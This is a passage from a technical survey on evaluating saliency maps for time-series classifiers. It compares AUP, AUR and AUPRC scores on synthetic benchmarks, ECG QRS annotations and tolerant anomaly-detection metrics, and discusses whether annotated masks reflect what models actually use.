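The two tests cannot separate good rankings from bad ones, because nearly every method gets an AUP close to 1. This happens because each input contributes separately to a sum of squares, so changing one input at a time reveals everything about the function.

A formula in which inputs interact would be a harder test than a sum of squares, and its relevant inputs would be just as certain. Suppose the output is the larger of two inputs, and both equal 3. With a zero baseline, occlusion gives each a score of 0, because the output stays at 3 when either one is replaced. Shapley value sampling gives each an average score of 1.5, because the first input it restores adds 3 and the other adds nothing. Occlusion would miss both relevant inputs, and AUPRC would fall along with AUP and AUR. Time series often contain this kind of redundancy, for example when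 two sensors record the same event, but a sum of squares has none.

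## Tests on trained models with planted signals

A trained network is harder to explain than a sum of squares because no one specified how it combines its inputs. A planted signal still provides a ground-truth mask for scoring the network's saliency maps.

### The 2020 benchmark

Ismail and colleagues used ten layouts for the block of relevant inputs in their 50-by-50 series. The layouts differ in the block's size, shape and position. In eight of them, the classes differ in whether the planted constant, 1, is added or subtracted. In the two "positional" layouts, the class depends on where the block lies, either in time or among the variables. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, which reuses the benchmark, lists the exact sizes:

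| Layouts | Relevant time steps | Relevant variables | Base rate | Precision of a map that marks the right time steps but every variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, Moving Middle | 30 | 30 | 36% | 60% |
| Small Middle, Moving Small Middle | 15 | 15 | 9% | 30% |
| Rare Time, Moving Rare Time | 6 | 40 | 9.6% | 80% |
| Rare Feature, Moving Rare Feature | 40 | 6 | 9.6% | 12% |
| Positional Time, Positional Feature | 20 | 20 | 16% | 40% |

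The last two columns can be calculated from the sizes. The 2020 paper gives a base rate below 5% for the rare layouts, so either the layouts changed between the papers or the earlier figure is wrong.

Seven random processes generate the background, which makes 70 datasets. The simplest is uncorrelated Gaussian noise. The others include sine waves with noise and autoregressive series in which each value is 0.9 times the previous value, plus noise.

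On each dataset, Ismail and colleagues trained four kinds of network. An LSTM processes the series one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. An LSTM variant with input-cell attention can use inputs from several time steps at once. A temporal convolutional network (TCN) slides filters along the time axis, and a Transformer relates every time step to every other. The researchers compared ten saliency methods with a random baseline.

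They kept only models with an accuracy above 95%, since a map of a network that never learned the signal would prove little. But the filter is easy to pass, because with Gaussian noise of variance 1, a classifier that averages just three cells of the block is right 96% of the time.

Ismail and colleagues conclude that model architecture had the largest effect on precision and recall, and that no saliency method clearly stood out. In many cases the maps were little better than random ones.

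### Right time steps, wrong variables

The separate scores for time steps and for variables show whether a map picks the wrong time steps or the wrong variables, which precision and recall over all 2,500 inputs do not show. A time step or a variable counts as relevant if any of its inputs carries the signal.

A map that marks exactly the right time steps but highlights all 50 variables at each of them is perfect on the time axis and no better than chance on the variable axis. Its overall precision is 80% in the Rare Time layouts but only 12% in the Rare Feature layouts (last column of the table). The same fault can therefore look mild or severe in an overall score, depending on the layout.

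The real maps had roughly this fault. The area under the precision-recall curve was higher on the time axis than on the variable axis. Base rates do not explain the gap, because they average 44% on both axes over the ten layouts. On the variable axis, AUR was very high and AUP very low, which Ismail and colleagues interpret as the maps highlighting most variables at an informative time step. Their interpretation works if a variable counts as found once the selection contains any of its cells. If the scoring instead sums each variable's saliency, an even spread gives a weighted AUR of only 0.5. The paper does not state which rule it uses.

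Two further comparisons support the finding about variables. Ismail and colleagues treated the grid as an image and trained an ordinary image network on it. That network's gradients were highest on cells relevant on both axes, while the TCN's gradients mostly followed the time axis. They also fed 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits to a TCN in different shapes. The maps were readable when the network received one variable over 784 time steps, and harder to read when it received two variables over 392 steps or 28 variables over 28 steps. They call the exact mechanism an open question.

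Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, works with any saliency method. It blanks out one time step at a time and measures how much the whole saliency map changes. At the time steps with large changes, it does the same for each variable. An input's final score is the product of the two changes. A 50-by-50 grid requires computing up to 2,550 saliency maps, although a version that treats the axes separately needs about 100.

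### The printed scores against chance

The main text of the 2020 paper gives scores for the TCN on two of the large-block layouts. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over several baselines, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The last row gives the values that the weighted definition implies for a shuffled map, which are not from the paper.

| Method | AUP, Middle Box | AUR, Middle Box | AUP, Moving Box | AUR, Moving Box |
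|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.328 | 0.457 | 0.229 | 0.394 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.435 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.451 | 0.247 | 0.395 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.381 | 0.471 | 0.326 | 0.456 |
| Shuffled map | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

Rescaling improves every score for plain gradients. But only one of the sixteen published values is above chance: the rescaled gradient's AUP on Middle Box, by 0.02. If the code sets precision to 0 at the 0% level, where no inputs are selected, the chance level for AUP falls to 0.34, and DeepSHAP's AUP on Middle Box just reaches it.

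Gradients of a TCN can score above a random baseline, so the low values in this table don't show that they are useless. In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, the same architecture on the Middle layout has an AUP 0.127 above the random baseline for gradients and 0.365 above it for DeepSHAP. Subtracting 0.365 from the DeepSHAP value in the table would give a random map a negative AUP, which is impossible, so the two papers must have used different models, data or calculations. Neither explains the difference, and the 2020 table does not specify which of the seven backgrounds it covers. A random-baseline row would have shown whether the low values come from the maps or the calculation.

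NeurIPS accepted the benchmark and published a meta-review summarizing the referees' debate. The meta-reviewer called datasets with known saliency a worthy contribution and found the idea of using them as a sort of "unit test" appealing, but also saw merit in the criticism that results on synthetic data may not carry over to real data. The comparison with unit tests fits hand-written functions better than trained models, because a low score on a hand-written function cannot be due to a fault in the network.

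### Scores relative to a random map

The chance level for AUP is the base rate, which ranges from 0.09 to 0.36 across the ten layouts. Subtracting a random baseline puts chance at 0 in every layout, which makes an average over the layouts meaningful. The formulas suggest that this is a better reason to report differences from the baseline than the one given in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, which is variation between models.

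Distances from chance are still not comparable across layouts, because AUP can fall 0.36 below chance in Middle but only 0.09 below it in Small Middle. For gradients of an LSTM, the differences are −0.280 in Middle, −0.071 in Small Middle and −0.076 in Rare Time, although AUP is about a fifth of its chance value in all three.

These maps are much worse than random, although the paper describes negative values as similar to random assignment. This is probably because an LSTM's saliency fades for early inputs and concentrates on the last time steps, which contain no signal when the block is centred. The same research group had found this fault earlier. The 2021 paper also tests for it by placing blocks early, in the middle or late, and finds that the AUP and AUR of a normally trained LSTM rise as the block moves later.

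Weighted AUR can miss the problem. In the Middle layout, the LSTM's gradient maps score 0.072 above random on AUR. In Rare Feature, they score 0.182 above random on AUR, higher than the TCN's 0.152, even though their AUP is 0.063 below random and the TCN's is 0.058 above.

The mean differences over the ten layouts, which cover six gradient-based methods and the same four architectures, support the claim that architecture matters more than the saliency method, but only for AUP. With normal training, the average AUP over the six methods differs from random by 0.20 for the TCN, 0.15 for the LSTM with input-cell attention, 0.00 for the Transformer and −0.10 for the plain LSTM. When averaged over the four architectures, the methods differ from random by between 0.00 and 0.10. The range across architectures is therefore about three times the range across methods. For AUR, the two ranges are nearly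 equal, at 0.13 and 0.12.

The paper proposes a training procedure that assigns random values to the inputs with the smallest gradients and penalises the network if its output changes. With Integrated Gradients on a TCN, the procedure raises the mean AUP difference from 0.233 to 0.291 and the AUR difference from 0.191 to 0.210. For Transformers, the paper concludes that the procedure improves recall but not precision. The mean differences do not support this conclusion, since AUR falls for four of the six methods.

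### A test in which the relevant variable switches

Crabbé and van der Schaar used a smaller planted signal, with three variables over 200 time steps. A hidden state determines which variable matters at each step. In state 0, the second variable sets the probability that the label is 1, and in state 1, the third variable does. Only one of the three inputs is relevant at each step, so the base rate is 1/3. They trained a recurrent network on 800 series, computed maps for 200 others, and repeated the experiment five times.

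| Method | AUP | AUR | AUPRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Occlusion | 0.63 | 0.45 | at most 0.70 | at most 0.85 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.57 | 0.20 | at most 0.70 | at most 0.85 |
| FIT | 0.44 | 0.60 | at most 0.70 | at most 0.85 |

Dynamask leads Integrated Gradients by 0.32 on AUP but by only 0.06 on AUPRC and 0.02 on AUROC. The two methods rank the inputs almost equally well, and most of the gap in AUP comes from the sizes of the scores. Dynamask scored only 32% of the inputs above 0.5, compared with 87% for Integrated Gradients. Even if that 87% included every relevant input, its precision at that threshold would be only 0.38. A reader who wants a short list of inputs from Integrated Gradients can raise the threshold.

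AUP also doesn't show that Integrated Gradients is the second-best method here. Integrated Gradients ranks below occlusion and DeepLIFT by AUP, but above both by AUPRC and AUROC.

Dynamask's own figures are not very consistent with each other. Its maps are nearly binary, so selecting 32% of the inputs with a precision near 0.88 should capture about 84% of the relevant ones, but the published AUR is 0.70.

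There is a more serious problem with the test itself. According to the transition probabilities printed in the paper's appendix, the next state is 1 with a probability of 0.9, whatever the current state is. If the code uses these probabilities, the third variable is the relevant one about 90% of the time. A map that always gives the third variable 1 and the other two 0, without consulting the network at all, would then get these scores:

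| Map | AUP | AUR | AUPRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third variable always 1, others 0 (calculated) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Dynamask (published) | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a method can follow a change in which variable matters. Dynamask's settings also favoured a steady map, because in this test, unlike the ones on hand-written functions, it penalised scores that change from one time step to the next. It searched for the share of inputs to select between 15% and 35%, and the true share is just below the upper limit. Scoring the time steps in state 0 separately would make the test more demanding.

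### FreqShapes, SeqComb and LowVar

Many recent papers use datasets from *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency* by Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, which introduced the saliency method TimeX. Each dataset has four classes. In FreqShapes, the class depends on the shape of a recurring spike and on how often it recurs. In SeqComb, it depends on which combination of rising and falling stretches the series contains. In LowVar, it depends on the average level of a stretch of unusually low variance and on which variable the stretch appears in.

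*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) lists 6,100 series for each dataset. FreqShapes has one variable and 50 time steps. The others have 200 time steps, with one variable in SeqComb-UV, four in SeqComb-MV and two in LowVar. The paper does not list the base rates, so readers cannot compare the AUP values with chance.

The TimeX++ paper compares seven methods, including its own, on a Transformer. WinIT, like Dynamask, perturbs the inputs. CoRTX learns to produce explanations by comparing similar and dissimilar examples (contrastive learning). SGT + Grad takes plain gradients after saliency-guided training. TimeX trains a second, more interpretable network to imitate the Transformer. Each table cell gives AUP, AUR and AUPRC under the threshold definition.

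| Method | FreqShapes | SeqComb-UV | SeqComb-MV | LowVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.691, 0.598, 0.752 | 0.816, 0.287, 0.576 | 0.748, 0.258, 0.330 | 0.483, 0.817, 0.869 |
| Dynamask | 0.295, 0.504, 0.220 | 0.878, 0.103, 0.442 | 0.548, 0.195, 0.314 | 0.164, 0.211, 0.139 |
| WinIT | 0.555, 0.456, 0.507 | 0.787, 0.225, 0.457 | 0.759, 0.208, 0.281 | 0.114, 0.384, 0.167 |
| CoRTX | 0.494, 0.326, 0.698 | 0.824, 0.175, 0.564 | 0.563, 0.346, 0.363 | 0.328, 0.471, 0.498 |
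| SGT + Grad | 0.414, 0.393, 0.531 | 0.783, 0.214, 0.573 | 0.497, 0.429, 0.489 | 0.213, 0.353, 0.345 |
| TimeX | 0.722, 0.638, 0.832 | 0.941, 0.338, 0.712 | 0.833, 0.387, 0.688 | 0.545, 0.900, 0.867 |
| TimeX++ | 0.781, 0.662, 0.891 | 0.907, 0.406, 0.847 | 0.878, 0.391, 0.759 | 0.806, 0.833, 0.947 |

TimeX++ has the highest AUPRC on all four datasets, but another method has a higher AUP on one of them and a higher AUR on two. Dynamask, which did well on the sum of squares and the two-state test, has the lowest AUPRC on three of the four datasets and the second-lowest on the other.

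On these datasets, the saliency method can affect AUPRC more than the architecture does. The same paper repeats the comparison for five of the methods with an LSTM and a convolutional network. On FreqShapes, a method's average AUPRC over the three networks ranges from 0.24 for Dynamask to 0.93 for TimeX++, while a network's average over the five methods ranges from 0.64 to 0.71. On SeqComb-MV, the two ranges are about equally wide. The 2020 conclusion about architectures may therefore hold only for the gradient and perturbation methods in that benchmark.

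The best method can still change with the network. On FreqShapes, Integrated Gradients has a higher AUPRC than TimeX++ with the convolutional network (0.991 against 0.913), but trails TimeX++ by 0.14 with the Transformer. On SeqComb-MV, TimeX scores 0.688 with the Transformer and 0.130 with the LSTM.

In some newer datasets, the same short planted pattern is relevant in one context but not in another. Zhang and colleagues use four synthetic datasets of this kind, so a method cannot succeed by detecting the pattern alone. They report that CoLaX, which they designed for such cases, improves AUPRC by 30% on average over the strongest competing method.

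### How often the measures disagree

On SeqComb-UV, Dynamask beats Integrated Gradients on AUP, 0.878 to 0.816, but loses on AUPRC, 0.442 to 0.576. This is probably because Dynamask gives high scores to few of the relevant inputs (its AUR is 0.103), and AUP does not penalise it for giving the rest low scores.

Such reversals are common. Seven methods form 21 pairs on each dataset, or 84 in the whole table. The next table shows how many pairs two measures rank in opposite orders.

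| Dataset | AUP against AUPRC | AUR against AUPRC | AUP against AUR | Any disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SeqComb-UV | 8 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| SeqComb-MV | 8 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| LowVar | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Total of 84 pairs | 20 | 14 | 24 | 29 |

Two unrelated measures would disagree on about 42 of the 84 pairs. The three measures are therefore related, but for about one pair in three, which method looks better depends on the measure used. Only two of the 29 disagreements would disappear if differences below 0.01 counted as ties.

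AUP disagrees with the other two metrics about which method is better in 15 of the 29 pairs, and AUR does in nine. In the remaining five, one method scores higher on both AUP and AUR but lower on AUPRC. The clearest case is on FreqShapes, where WinIT beats CoRTX on AUP (0.555 to 0.494) and AUR (0.456 to 0.326) but has a much lower AUPRC (0.507 to 0.698). CoRTX ranks the inputs better, but the sizes of its scores lower both its AUP and its AUR.

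Most of the reversals between AUP and AUPRC occur on the two SeqComb datasets. Relevant inputs get low scores there, and no method has an AUR above 0.43. On SeqComb-UV, all seven methods have an AUP between 0.78 and 0.94, while AUPRC ranges from 0.44 to 0.85. One would expect this if a few high-scoring inputs determine most of AUP. Almost every method gets those few right, and the methods differ further down the ranking.

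Deliberately breaking a method can also improve its AUR. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* tests TimeX++ with parts of its training objective removed. One of these parts rewards explanations that preserve the classifier's prediction, and without it the method has little reason to find the relevant inputs.

| Version of TimeX++ | Dataset | AUP | AUR | AUPRC |
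|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | FreqShapes | 0.781 | 0.662 | 0.891 |
| Without the reward for preserving the prediction | FreqShapes | 0.196 | 0.768 | 0.225 |
| Complete | SeqComb-MV | 0.878 | 0.391 | 0.759 |
| Without the reward for preserving the prediction | SeqComb-MV | 0.057 | 0.330 | 0.095 |
| Without another part of the objective | SeqComb-MV | 0.053 | 0.628 | 0.069 |

In two of the three broken versions, AUR goes up while AUP and AUPRC fall sharply. An explainer that gives high scores to most inputs would produce this pattern.

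### What the error bars cover

Published scores often have very small error bars. In the table of seven methods, most error bars are between 0.001 and 0.004, so nearly every difference looks significant. A second paper from 2026 suggests that the real uncertainty is much larger.

In *Beyond Sufficiency*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) introduce TimePNS, a method that favours inputs whose removal would change the prediction. They test it on FreqShapes, SeqComb-MV and LowVar, also with a Transformer, and describe their error bars as standard deviations over five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. For Dynamask, WinIT, CoRTX, SGT + Grad and TimeX, all 45 of their scores match the other paper's after rounding to three decimals. Separate runs would be very unlikely to match this closely, so the two papers almost certainly share one set of results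 for these methods, and their agreement does not count as a replication.

The scores for TimeX++ do differ, and the differences change the ranking by AUPRC:

| Dataset | TimePNS | TimeX++ in *Beyond Sufficiency* | TimeX++ in its own paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqComb-MV | 0.746 | 0.666 | 0.759 |
| LowVar | 0.919 | 0.896 | 0.947 |
| FreqShapes | 0.857 | 0.829 | 0.891 |

TimePNS scores higher than TimeX++ on all three datasets when the TimeX++ scores come from Ma and colleagues, but lower on all three when they come from the TimeX++ paper. On SeqComb-MV, the two TimeX++ scores differ by 0.093, more than 40 times the larger of their error bars. The papers may have used different versions of the method, different settings or different classifiers, and error bars over folds don't capture these differences.

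The two-state test has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Crabbé and van der Schaar report an AUROC of 0.93 for Dynamask, with a standard deviation that rounds to 0.00. In a separate appendix experiment on 100 series from the same setup, Dynamask scores 0.90 with the same perturbation method and 0.86 with one that uses only past values. Integrated Gradients scores 0.91, which is between Dynamask's two results for the same perturbation method. To show that one method ranks inputs better than another by a few hundredths, researchers would need to run both on the same trained networks and repeat the comparison over several reasonable settings of each.

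## Tests on real sequences with annotated relevant parts

Planted signals may be unlike anything that occurs in practice. Real recordings avoid this problem, but someone has to decide which parts are relevant. Heart recordings (ECGs) are suitable because doctors already have rules for which part of a heartbeat indicates which disorder. Queen and colleagues used one of these rules to make the ECG dataset they introduced with TimeX.

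### Heartbeats with the QRS complex marked

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. A normal beat consists of a small P wave, a sharp spike called the QRS complex, and a broader T wave. The QRS complex occurs while the electrical signal spreads through the two lower chambers. In a bundle branch block, the signal reaches one of these chambers late, which widens the QRS complex and changes its shape.

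Queen and colleagues cut recordings of 47 people from the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database into 92,511 one-second windows of 360 time steps each. They trained a Transformer to tell normal beats from left and right bundle branch blocks. Their ground-truth mask marked the QRS complex, because doctors diagnose both blocks from it. They scored only the abnormal windows, because a normal beat is one without a fault, and an absence is hard to locate.

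A simple detector first found the beats. Two cardiologists then independently added missed beats, deleted false ones and corrected the labels of abnormal ones. Queen and colleagues located the QRS complexes with NeuroKit, a software package for physiological signals. The mask is therefore based on an expert diagnosis, a general medical rule and an automatic measurement. No cardiologist marked which time steps were decisive in a particular recording.

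Queen and colleagues do not report the base rate, but it is probably between 10% and 15%. A bundle branch block typically widens the QRS complex to at least 120 milliseconds, which is 43 time steps, or 12% of a window with one beat. A version of TimeX without an essential part of its training objective has an AUP of 0.13, about what a random map would get at that base rate.

### Why Integrated Gradients leads on AUP

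*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* lists these ECG scores next to the synthetic results in the previous section:

| Method | AUPRC | AUP | AUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.418 | 0.595 | 0.320 |
| Dynamask | 0.328 | 0.525 | 0.108 |
| WinIT | 0.305 | 0.443 | 0.347 |
| CoRTX | 0.374 | 0.497 | 0.303 |
| SGT + Grad | 0.314 | 0.424 | 0.264 |
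| TimeX | 0.472 | 0.566 | 0.446 |
| TimeX++ | 0.660 | 0.726 | 0.460 |

TimeX scores higher than Integrated Gradients on AUPRC and AUR but lower on AUP. Which method is better depends on the measure in 7 of the 21 pairs, about as often as on the synthetic data.

The likely reason is that Integrated Gradients gives high scores to only a few steps of the QRS complex. Its scores scale with the input's distance from the baseline, which Queen and colleagues left at Captum's default of zero. So the tip of the spike can score highly, while steps where the trace crosses zero score close to zero, even in the middle of the complex. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) describes similar dips in gradient-based ECG maps. In its example, the maps still agree fairly well with an expert's marks, with a Dice coefficient of 0.71 (twice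 the overlap divided by the combined size of the two selections).

A few high scores raise AUP more than AUR. TimeX penalises differences between neighbouring steps, so it highlights longer stretches. Queen and colleagues count this as an advantage on the ECG data. But on their synthetic data, they consider AUR less important than AUP because the signals contain redundant information. The same argument may apply to a QRS complex, since a network might recognise a block from only part of the complex.

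TimeX's higher AUR is weak evidence that it finds the QRS complex better. Changing or reducing TimeX's training objective can raise AUR while lowering AUP, as happened with two of the broken versions of TimeX++ on synthetic data. In three such variants of TimeX, AUP falls from the full version's 0.57 to 0.49, 0.33 and 0.13, while AUR rises from 0.45 to 0.48, 0.51 and 0.55. TimeX's lead of 0.054 on AUPRC is better evidence, because it shows that TimeX ranks the marked steps higher.

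That lead comes from a single set of experiments, although three papers report it. *TIMEX++* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reprints Queen and colleagues' scores for the six older methods to four decimals, and the 2026 table rounds them to three. Queen and colleagues call the error margins standard errors, while Liu and colleagues call the same numbers standard deviations. With five folds, a standard deviation is more than twice the standard error, so one description must be wrong. The gap in AUP is many times the margin either way, but the heartbeats come from only 47 people, so narrow margins over thousands of them are weak evidence about new patients.

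### Coarse and incomplete marks

A correctly placed QRS mask can still hide differences between maps. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) compares ECG maps with diagnostic guidelines by measuring how much saliency falls in the relevant part of the heartbeat. For bundle branch blocks, some methods put nearly all of it on the tip of the spike, while others spread it along the whole QRS complex. Doctors tell left and right blocks apart by the shape of the complex rather than its height, so the spread-out maps fit the guidelines better. The measure can't distinguish the two kinds of map because the mask covers the entire complex.

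AUR would distinguish them because it rises as the saliency spreads over the marked steps. This is an advantage over measures that depend only on whether the saliency is inside the mask. But a high AUR would still not show that the network had recognised the shape.

Annotations can also leave out relevant parts of the input. *IECG* (2026), a paper on an ECG model that localises abnormalities, discusses a recording with both left bundle branch block and first-degree atrioventricular block. The sign of the second disorder is a delay of more than 200 milliseconds between the start of the P wave and the QRS complex. The annotations cover the QRS complex but not this interval, so a map that correctly highlights both gets false positives for the interval.

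Incomplete annotations of this kind lower AUP and AUPRC. AUR depends only on the annotated inputs, apart from normalisation, so it stays about the same if those inputs are typical of all the relevant inputs.

### Labels for every time step

Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, used labels that already existed for another purpose. Their recordings come from motion and magnetic sensors on an electric screwdriver, and every time step has a label for the activity in progress. They trained networks to predict these labels and then checked whether the saliency for an activity fell within the stretch labeled with it. Their localization measure works as follows:

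1. Keep the network's prediction at a time step only if at least one sensor channel scores above a set fraction of the map's maximum.
2. For each labeled stretch, calculate how much of it the remaining correct predictions cover.
3. Average the results over all stretches.

The calculation can also give more weight to the front, middle or back of each stretch.

GradCAM did best of the nine saliency methods on U-Time, a convolutional network, and matched the labeled segments almost perfectly. It computes gradients only as far back as the last convolutional layer, then stretches the coarse map to the length of the input. The other methods matched the labels only partly, and the scores from Kernel SHAP, a perturbation method, seemed random.

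GradCAM leads partly because the measure is a form of recall at one threshold and does not penalize saliency outside the stretch. A map with the same positive score everywhere would keep every prediction, so its result would equal the network's own recall. Smooth, broad maps therefore have an advantage, as they do on AUR.

Saliency was also higher in the middle of the labeled stretches than at either end. Löffler and colleagues take this as a sign that the labels extend further than necessary, but the network may instead need only the middle of an activity to recognise it. The scores cannot distinguish between these explanations. No saliency method worked reliably on their second network, a bidirectional LSTM, although this network was slightly more accurate than U-Time (85% against 83%).

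### A peak just outside the window

A good map can score poorly if the labels run too long or begin too late. Suppose a series has 30 time steps and the mask marks steps 10 to 12. A saliency map has one peak, with scores of 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 on five consecutive steps and 0 elsewhere. The table shows what happens as the peak moves to the right. The last column allows some tolerance at the edges, as explained below.

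| Highest score at | AUP | AUR | AUPRC | AUROC | AUP with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 11, middle of the window | 0.92 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Step 12, last step of the window | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Step 13, one step outside | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Step 14, two steps outside | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Step 25, far outside | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.00 |

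When the peak is one step outside the annotated steps, a threshold of 0.6 selects steps 12, 13 and 14. Steps 13 and 14 are false positives, and steps 10 and 11 are misses, so this small shift lowers both precision and recall. When the peak is two steps outside, AUP is almost as low as for a peak at the other end of the series, although a person would judge the two maps very differently.

How much a shift lowers the scores depends on the length of the window. If a binary map matches a 43-step QRS complex except for a shift of two steps, its precision and recall are both 95%. The same shift lowers the scores much more for short marks, such as the spikes in FreqShapes.

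### Measures with tolerance at the edges

Research on anomaly detection faces the same problem, because detectors also score each time step, and researchers compare the scores with marked windows. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) attributes errors in the edges of these windows to human judgment and noise. One remedy it lists is a time-tolerant F-score, which counts a detection as correct if it is within a set number of steps of a true anomaly.

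Boniol, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *VUS*, make the tolerance gradual. They add a buffer on both sides of each marked window, where a selected step counts as partly relevant. With a buffer length of ℓ, a step at distance k from the window gets the label

√(1 − k/ℓ)

for distances up to ℓ/2. For ℓ = 4, the first step outside the window counts as 0.87 of a relevant step and the second as 0.71. The last column of the table applies these labels symmetrically to precision and then calculates AUP as usual. The peak one step outside now scores 0.83 instead of 0.21, while the distant peak still scores 0.

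The result depends on ℓ, so Boniol and colleagues repeat the calculation for buffer lengths from 0 up to a maximum. The precision-recall curves for the different lengths form a surface, and the measure is named after the volume under it. They do the same with ROC curves.

Recall is harder to adapt, because partly relevant steps change the total number of steps to be found. Boniol and colleagues set this total to the average of its values with and without the buffer, then multiply recall by the share of anomalies that the detector at least partly detects. For the centred peak in the table, this formula gives a recall of 1.22 at low thresholds, so anyone using it for AUR should cap recall at 1.

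Tolerance for small misalignments can change which of two detectors scores higher. On one heart recording, Boniol and colleagues compare an autoencoder with a one-class support vector machine. They judge by eye that the autoencoder is better, because it finds all the abnormal stretches with fewer false alarms, but its scores are slightly misaligned with the labels. The autoencoder's AUPRC is 0.57, against 0.73 for the support vector machine. With a buffer to allow for this misalignment, the autoencoder scores 0.89 and the support vector machine 0.83.

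Even a one-step error can greatly affect scores on other data too. *A general extractor for coherent patterns across time-frequency measurements* (2026) scores a model that marks patterns in grids of time and frequency. Allowing an error of one cell raises AUPRC from 0.49 to 0.72 on one dataset and from 0.19 to 0.54 on another.

Part of any such gain is automatic, because tolerance also raises the scores of random maps. In the 30-step example, the buffer doubles the chance level of AUP from 0.10 to 0.20. The problem is worse when marked windows are long or frequent. *Evaluation of Stress Detection as Time Series Events* (2025) includes a dataset in which events fill 57% of the time. On that dataset, a random baseline scores about 0.5 on the ordinary F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and above 0.7 on every tolerant version. Reports of a tolerant AUP should therefore include the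 exact AUP and a random baseline scored with the same tolerance.

For the ECG data, a buffer would probably help TimeX more than Integrated Gradients. Smooth maps tend to run past the edges of the QRS complex, whereas a narrow peak at the tip of the spike gains nothing from a buffer. The gap in AUP is only 0.03, so the reversal could disappear. A buffer makes less sense for planted signals because their edges are exact.

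Adding up the saliency in whole regions of the heartbeat also makes exact edges matter less. *GRAIL* (2026) does this for 40 abnormal beats from a task on premature ventricular contractions, which are early beats that start in the lower chambers. The QRS complex has the highest total in 31 of them. The totals depend on how one divides the beat. The flat background has the second-highest mean total, 3.42 against 5.07 for the QRS complex, but only because it combines six separate spans, none of which averages more than 0.89.

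### Human rationales for text

Text benchmarks have a similar ground truth called a rationale, which is the set of words that a person marked as the reason for a label. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of such datasets, uses AUPRC to evaluate saliency maps that give each token (a word or part of a word) a score. AUPRC is still used, for example in *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), which applies it to hate-speech detection.

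*ERASER* also relaxes exact matching, which it describes as too harsh for models that select passages outright. A selected passage counts as correct if the text it shares with a marked passage is more than half of the text the two cover together. A passage that starts one word early can therefore still match, but the AUPRC for graded scores has no such tolerance.

Text rationales are often incomplete, like the ECG marks that omit an interval. Most rationales in *ERASER* are sufficient to justify the label but may not include all the evidence. If a film review contains five harsh sentences and the annotator marks only one, a map that highlights all five gets a precision of about 20%. For some of its datasets, *ERASER* therefore includes comprehensive rationales for at least part of the test set. Precision and AUPRC are easier to interpret on those examples because a highlighted word outside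 the marks is more likely to be a real mistake.

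## Whether the marked inputs are the ones the model uses

A ground-truth mask marks the inputs where an experimenter put the signal or where an expert sees it, while a saliency map is supposed to show which inputs the trained model used. AUP and AUR are fair scores for the map only if these are the same inputs, so using these scores assumes that an accurate model relies on all the marked inputs and no others.

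Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, identify and reject this assumption in the 2020 benchmark. They point out that a model may need only part of the planted signal and may also use information outside it. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, describe the problem as confusing ground truth about the process that generated the data with ground truth about the model's behaviour, including any reliance on spurious correlations.

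### When part of the signal is enough

Suppose a network has 100 inputs, 20 of which carry the same signal, each with its own noise. If the average of any three of those 20 is accurate enough, the network can use only three. A map that scores those three inputs 1 and all others 0 describes this network exactly, but its recall is only 3/20 = 0.15. Scoring all 20 inputs 1 would give perfect recall, even though the network doesn't use 17 of them.

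In the 2020 benchmark, a model can be accurate without using most of the marked inputs. On Gaussian noise, the Middle layout marks 900 cells, and a classifier needs only three of them to pass the accuracy filter. The best possible classifier would average all 900, but ten cells already give an accuracy of 99.9%, so a network gains almost no accuracy by using the rest.

Ma and colleagues give an example of redundancy in a trained network. Three saliency methods each ranked the time steps of a series from the Epilepsy dataset, and the top half from each method was enough to preserve the network's prediction. Replacing that half lowered the network's confidence by 0.740 for their own method, TimePNS, by 0.514 for TimeX++, and by only 0.001 for TimeX. The half that TimeX ranked lower was therefore also enough. Ma and colleagues still treat the marked regions of their synthetic datasets as both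 sufficient and necessary when they report AUP and AUR.

### Accurate models that rely on unmarked inputs

The second half of the assumption can fail even for the best possible classifier. In one of the 2020 backgrounds, each value is 0.9 times the previous value plus noise. Neighbouring values therefore share most of their noise, and subtracting an unmarked value from the marked one next to it cancels much of it. The standard formula for the best linear classifier multiplies the inverse of the noise covariance by the difference between the class averages. For a variable that carries the signal during steps 11 to 40, it gives these weights, up to a common factor:

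- 0.91 for the first and last marked steps
- −0.90 for the unmarked step on either side of the block
- 0.01 for each of the 28 marked steps in between

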